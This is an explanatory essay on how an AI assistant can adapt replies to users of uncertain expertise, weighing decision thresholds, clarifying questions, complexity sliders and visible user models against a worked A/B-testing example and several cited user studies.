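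Inferring expertise from typing, as ExPerT does, probably doesn't count as emotion recognition under the Act either, because expertise isn't an emotion. Confidence is harder to classify, because the Act's examples of emotions include embarrassment, shame and satisfaction but not feeling sure of an answer, and the list isn't exhaustive. Since 2 August 2026, anyone using a system outside workplaces and schools to recognise emotions from biometric data has had to tell the people exposed to it.

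## Designs that need less guessing about the person

An assistant can correct the A/B tester's summary without deciding whether the tester is overconfident, because stopping a test at the first significant result produces false winners no matter who does it.

Estimating a person's skill is more useful when the outcome depends on it. Suppose someone writes that they are confident they can replace a light switch and only want the steps. Even if the assistant gives them the right steps, they can still get a shock, perhaps because they switched off the wrong circuit. An estimate also matters when the person's report is the only evidence. The assistant can't see the switch, so if the person writes "the power's off, I checked", how far to rely on that depends on whether they know how to check.

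The assistant can often ask about the task instead of guessing about the person. If a user says some wires are dead, it can ask what they tested them with and whether they tried the tester on a live socket first, since a tester with a flat battery also shows nothing. The answer is a better guide to the danger than how fluently the user writes.

### When a guess is worth acting on

Suppose the probability that a user needs some adjustment is p. Making the adjustment brings a benefit B if they need it and has a cost C if they don't. The expected gain is pB − (1 − p)C, which is positive when

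p > C / (B + C)

Doctors can use the same rule to decide whether to treat someone whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives Pauker and Kassirer's original version, 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating a sick person and H is the harm of treating a healthy one. In an example from *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20% judges a missed cancer to be four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

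An extra sentence of explanation takes about five seconds to read, which is a small loss for a user who already knows why repeated looks matter. If the benefit to someone who needs it is 20 times as large as that loss, the assistant should add it whenever the chance that the user needs it is above 1/21, or about 5%. The imaginary detector described earlier was right 80% of the time when 20% of users were markedly overprecise. If those are the users who need the sentence, the chance of needing it is 50% for users the detector flags and 6% for those it doesn't. Both are above 5%, so the assistant should add the sentence for everyone without using the detector.

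Withholding detail or talking down to someone does much more harm. An expert who gets a beginner's explanation instead of the exact cutoff may miss something they needed, and may stop trusting the assistant. If that harm is four times as large as the benefit of adjusting correctly, the probability that the user is overconfident must be at least 80% to justify the change. One flag puts it at only 50%, and two independent flags barely bring it to 80%.

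With these invented figures, the detector affects the decision only if the harm from a mistake is between one-sixteenth of the benefit and the full benefit. The benefit, B, must count only the improvement over the best reply that ignores the estimate. Ordinary corrections already work well on confident people, so pushing harder probably adds little, and a smaller B raises the threshold.

The assistant will rarely know B and C. Djulbegovic and colleagues point out that people weigh benefits and harms differently, so the right threshold for one patient may be wrong for another. Users likewise differ in how much they mind an unnecessary explanation, which some find insulting. One solution is to let users set the threshold themselves. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* describes LookOut, a Microsoft calendar assistant from the late 1990s that allowed this.

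### Asking first

LookOut read the email a user had open and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. It then did nothing, asked them, or filled in an appointment without asking. Asking is best when the probability is moderate, because an unwanted question is usually less annoying than an unwanted action.

If asking a question causes a loss of A and the user answers it correctly, asking is better than doing nothing when p is above A/B. Acting without asking is better than asking only when p is above 1 − A/C. For the adjustment above, where C is four times B, if A is a tenth of B, asking is the best choice when p is between 10% and 97.5%.

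Horvitz also recommends doing less, but doing it correctly, when the system is unsure. If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week. Similarly, an assistant that doesn't know when the A/B tester decided to stop can write a summary that is true regardless of when that was.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to language models. The method considers the possible answers to a question, estimates how much each would improve the final decision, and asks only if the average improvement outweighs the burden on the user. In guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping, it matched or beat the best alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. However, the researchers chose the size of that burden themselves and didn't measure how much questions bother people. The method also rules out questions whose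 answers would all lead to the same reply, such as asking the A/B tester about their degree.

If the assistant needs to know about the user's experience, it should ask a specific question. "Have you run a test with a planned stopping rule before?" is better than "Are you an expert?", which relies on a self-assessment that may be wrong. Experience is only a rough guide, though. Li and colleagues tailored a business software assistant's answers to people's jobs and experience, but people rated these answers as no better suited to their expertise than the ordinary ones (2.92 against 3.00 out of 5).

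Questions also take time, though well-chosen questions can take less. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, removed details from full descriptions of images and trained a small model to recover them by questioning a simulated user. They then tested the model with 76 people who were trying to reproduce reference images. It helped people get closer matches than the untrained model did, with fewer questions and in less time. People may be more sensitive to questions about their statistics than to questions about details in an image.

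A less obvious drawback of asking clarifying questions is that people then check the answer less carefully. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people made everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, each with three stated requirements. The assistant first asked half of the people two questions about their preferences. Two of the three replies each person saw broke a requirement, for example by proposing a two-week installation when the deadline was one week.

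| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Flawed replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Sound replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |

Some of the extra acceptance is reasonable, because the replies that followed questions also fitted people's preferences better. But people who had answered questions pointed out only 23% of errors in the parts of the decision the assistant had asked about, compared with 37% in other parts. They may have assumed that the assistant had taken care of whatever it asked about. If an assistant asks the A/B tester about the end date and then misstates the result, the tester may be less likely to notice.

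### Predictions, explanations and short checks

An assistant can test what a user knows without asking them to rate it. Before commenting on the summary, the assistant could ask, "If two identical pages ran for two weeks and you checked every day, how often would p fall below 0.05 at least once?" Someone who answers "5% of the time" probably doesn't know that repeated checks produce more false positives, while someone who answers "about 20%" does, however certain they sounded. The assistant could also ask why they ended the test when they did, which tests their understanding and may settle whether the result is valid.

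In the experiment by Eleftheriou and colleagues, people who had to explain a concept back to an assistant understood it somewhat better. Zheng and colleagues cite other research in which questions that made people reason about a model's answer helped them recognise flawed claims. They also cite studies in which making people deliberate reduced their overreliance on AI, but people rated these designs lower. That trade-off is reasonable for a tutor, but the A/B tester may not want to be quizzed.

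Asking several questions with known answers makes more sense for the light switch. Suppose half of the people who ask can do the job safely, and that they get 90% of safety questions right while the others get 40%. Someone who answers three out of three correctly then has a 92% chance of being able to do the job safely. The assistant can learn this much from three questions because it only needs to find out whether the person knows a few particular things, whereas measuring their calibration would take dozens or hundreds of questions.

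These figures are invented, and they assume that people don't look up the answers. Someone who knows the answers may also still be unable to handle the wires. An 8% chance of being wrong is too high when the mistake could kill someone. If failing to warn a person who needs it is 99 times as bad as warning one who doesn't, the assistant should give the warning whenever the chance that the person needs it is above 1%, so it should warn even people who pass.

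### Putting the error first

The assistant can also skip the questions and open with the error and its consequence: "If you checked daily and stopped because p fell below 0.05, a page that makes no difference had about a one-in-five chance of appearing to win." It then gives the polished summary.

Some indirect evidence supports this order. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, people who answered no questions had the requirements on screen next to a 200-word reply, but they pointed out the error in only 38% of the flawed replies. Although they were checking the assistant's work rather than their own, the result suggests that a busy user may well miss a warning in the last paragraph.

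A user who fixed the end date in advance has to read a warning that doesn't apply to them. If the assistant is wrong about the statistics, its mistake also appears in the most prominent place in the reply. Stating the condition ("if you stopped because...") reduces both problems, since the user can see at once whether the warning applies to them.

### Letting the user choose the level

If users can change the wording of an explanation themselves, it can suit them without the assistant guessing their level. In *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, Panigrahi and August (2026) built a chat interface with a slider that switches each answer between five levels of complexity. Sixteen people, mostly from universities, spent 15 minutes using it to explore unfamiliar scientific topics and another 15 with an ordinary chatbot.

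Thirteen of the 16 participants liked the slider's flexibility, and 13 found the ordinary chatbot's level inconsistent. Seven ended up typing the level they wanted into the ordinary chatbot. But 10 thought the slider's levels should differ more, and some could hardly tell neighbouring levels apart.

To see whether models could do better, Panigrahi and August had five of them write five versions of an answer to each of 98 scientific questions, for readers ranging from a college student to a senior researcher. Each version was supposed to contain more jargon and more facts than the one before, and to be longer. These are the percentages of questions for which a measure rose at every step:

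| Model | Jargon | Facts | Length | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with thinking | 46% | 33% | 87% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33% | 43% | 100% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18% | 24% | 99% | 6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 13% | 14% | 77% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 32% | 98% | 3% |

The models mostly just wrote more. The test is strict, though, because one wrong step out of four counts as a failure. At each step, Sonnet with thinking increased the jargon correctly in 77% to 99% of cases. Five versions in random order would rise at every step only once in 120 tries, so a score of 51% on this test is well above chance, although the paper describes it as close to chance. When the readers ranged from a child to an expert, Sonnet's score rose from 46% to 80%. A slider with fewer, more distinct levels would therefore probably work, and newer models may manage five.

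In the A/B tester's case, every level has to include the warning about daily checks. Most participants wanted simpler answers to contain less information, and a model that follows this preference might leave the warning out of the beginner version. An overconfident user may also choose a level that is too hard for them, but they will see the same verdict and can move the slider back.

Shneiderman (2026), in *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models*, proposes a broader set of visible options, arguing that people can recognise what they want more easily than they can describe it. For feedback, these might include "errors only" or "explain each correction". But controls take up space and attention, and many users will leave them on the default, so the default still has to be good.

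### Showing the user model

If an assistant estimates what a user is like, it can show them the estimate. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, a panel beside the chat that used probes of Llama-2-Chat to display the model's guesses about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, with a percentage for each. Users could set a guess to 0% or 100%, and the system then steered the model's activations to match and rewrote its answer.

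Nineteen people tried a chatbot that showed its guesses about them and let them change those guesses, while asking for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They strongly wanted to see the guesses (6.11 out of 7) and to use the controls (6.00). Nearly half found biased responses. One asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary, set socioeconomic status to low, and got eight days. A woman found the answers better after she set her gender to male, which made her trust the chatbot less. Five people found it uncomfortable to see the guesses at all.

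The guesses were right 78% of the time after six turns. A panel that always displayed "adult, college-educated, female" would have been right about 86% of the time (assuming nobody was over 64), because all 19 participants were adults with degrees and 11 were women. Averaged over whole conversations, the guesses were more accurate for men (70%) than for women (59%). But seeing even a wrong guess could help a user understand a strange answer. When the chatbot kept suggesting dresses to one man, the panel showed that the chatbot had classified him as female.

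Users can correct an assistant's guess about their age or gender because they know the right answer, but they are less reliable judges of their own overconfidence. A user who is too sure of their judgement will probably also be sure that the label "overconfident" is wrong, and will delete it. An underconfident user may accept a label that doesn't fit. The label would also draw the user's attention away from the work.

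Showing the messages behind each inference would be more useful. Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that did this, and their participants wanted to be able to correct false inferences and restrict the use of some true ones.

A complete list of an assistant's inferences about a user could be too long to check. In a small pilot, *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) tracked what models stored about two simulated users over eight rounds of conversation. Starting from three facts, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.1 each built up more than 120 inferred attributes, and few people would read that many to find the one that made an answer condescending. None of the models tested withdrew an inference because the user later contradicted it, although their instructions encouraged them to keep existing inferences.

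The assistant could instead show only the assumptions behind the current reply, including those about the task. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) tested an interface that let people edit a model's reasoning before it answered. People's average rating of their control rose from 4.19 to 5.75, and they became more aware of the model's assumptions. If the assistant writes "I've assumed you stopped when p fell below 0.05", the A/B tester can correct it in a few words without arguing about their own character.

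### Three replies to the A/B tester

An untailored reply could simply do what the message asks:

> Here's a cleaner version: "In a two-week A/B test, the new page clearly outperformed the old one (p = 0.04)."

An assistant that took the tester for an overconfident beginner might write:

> I'd be careful about feeling certain here. When you're new to testing, it's easy to read too much into a p-value. Each time you check the results, you become more likely to see a "winner" by chance, so this one may not be real. I'd suggest running the test again with a fixed end date, and I'll help you write it up once you have a result you can rely on.

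A reply based on the claim, with one question, might be:

> Did you fix the two-week end date before you started? If so, the p-value of 0.04 is valid, and you can say so in the summary. If you stopped because p had fallen below 0.05, the result is much weaker evidence, because with daily checks about one in five pages that make no difference would appear to win at some point. This version is accurate either way: "We ran an A/B test for two weeks and checked it daily. The new page was ahead when the test ended (p = 0.04)."

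The claim-based reply is also untailored in the sense that it doesn't depend on any estimate of the tester. This is how the three compare:

| Reply | If the guess is right: the tester didn't know about repeated looks and stopped at 0.04 | If the guess is wrong: the tester knew, and had fixed the end date |
|---|---|---|
| Polish only | They get a confident summary of what may be a fluke | They get what they asked for, slightly overstated |
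| Tailored to the trait | They learn about the problem but have no summary | They are told to repeat a valid test, in a tone meant for a beginner |
| Claim and question | They learn about the problem and have a summary they can use | They read a few extra sentences and can add the end date |

The trait-based reply has an advantage if the guess is right, because it pushes harder for a new test. Suppose that push is worth a day's work to a tester who needs it, while an unnecessary repeat wastes 14 days. The assistant should then choose the trait-based reply over the claim-based one only if it is more than 14/15, or about 93%, sure of its guess, and nothing in the message could justify that much confidence.

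An assistant can also misjudge the test after correctly guessing that the tester is overconfident. The tester may have worked with a colleague who insisted on a fixed end date, in which case an assistant giving the trait-based reply would reject a valid result. If a modest tester stopped early and wrote "I think the new page is better", an assistant looking for overconfidence would have no reason to object. The claim-based reply works for both testers because the assistant asks about the test.

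This design can still fail if the tester misremembers when they chose the end date, or says they fixed it in advance just to end the discussion. The summary will then wrongly state that the date was fixed in advance, though colleagues who know how the test was run can challenge that claim.
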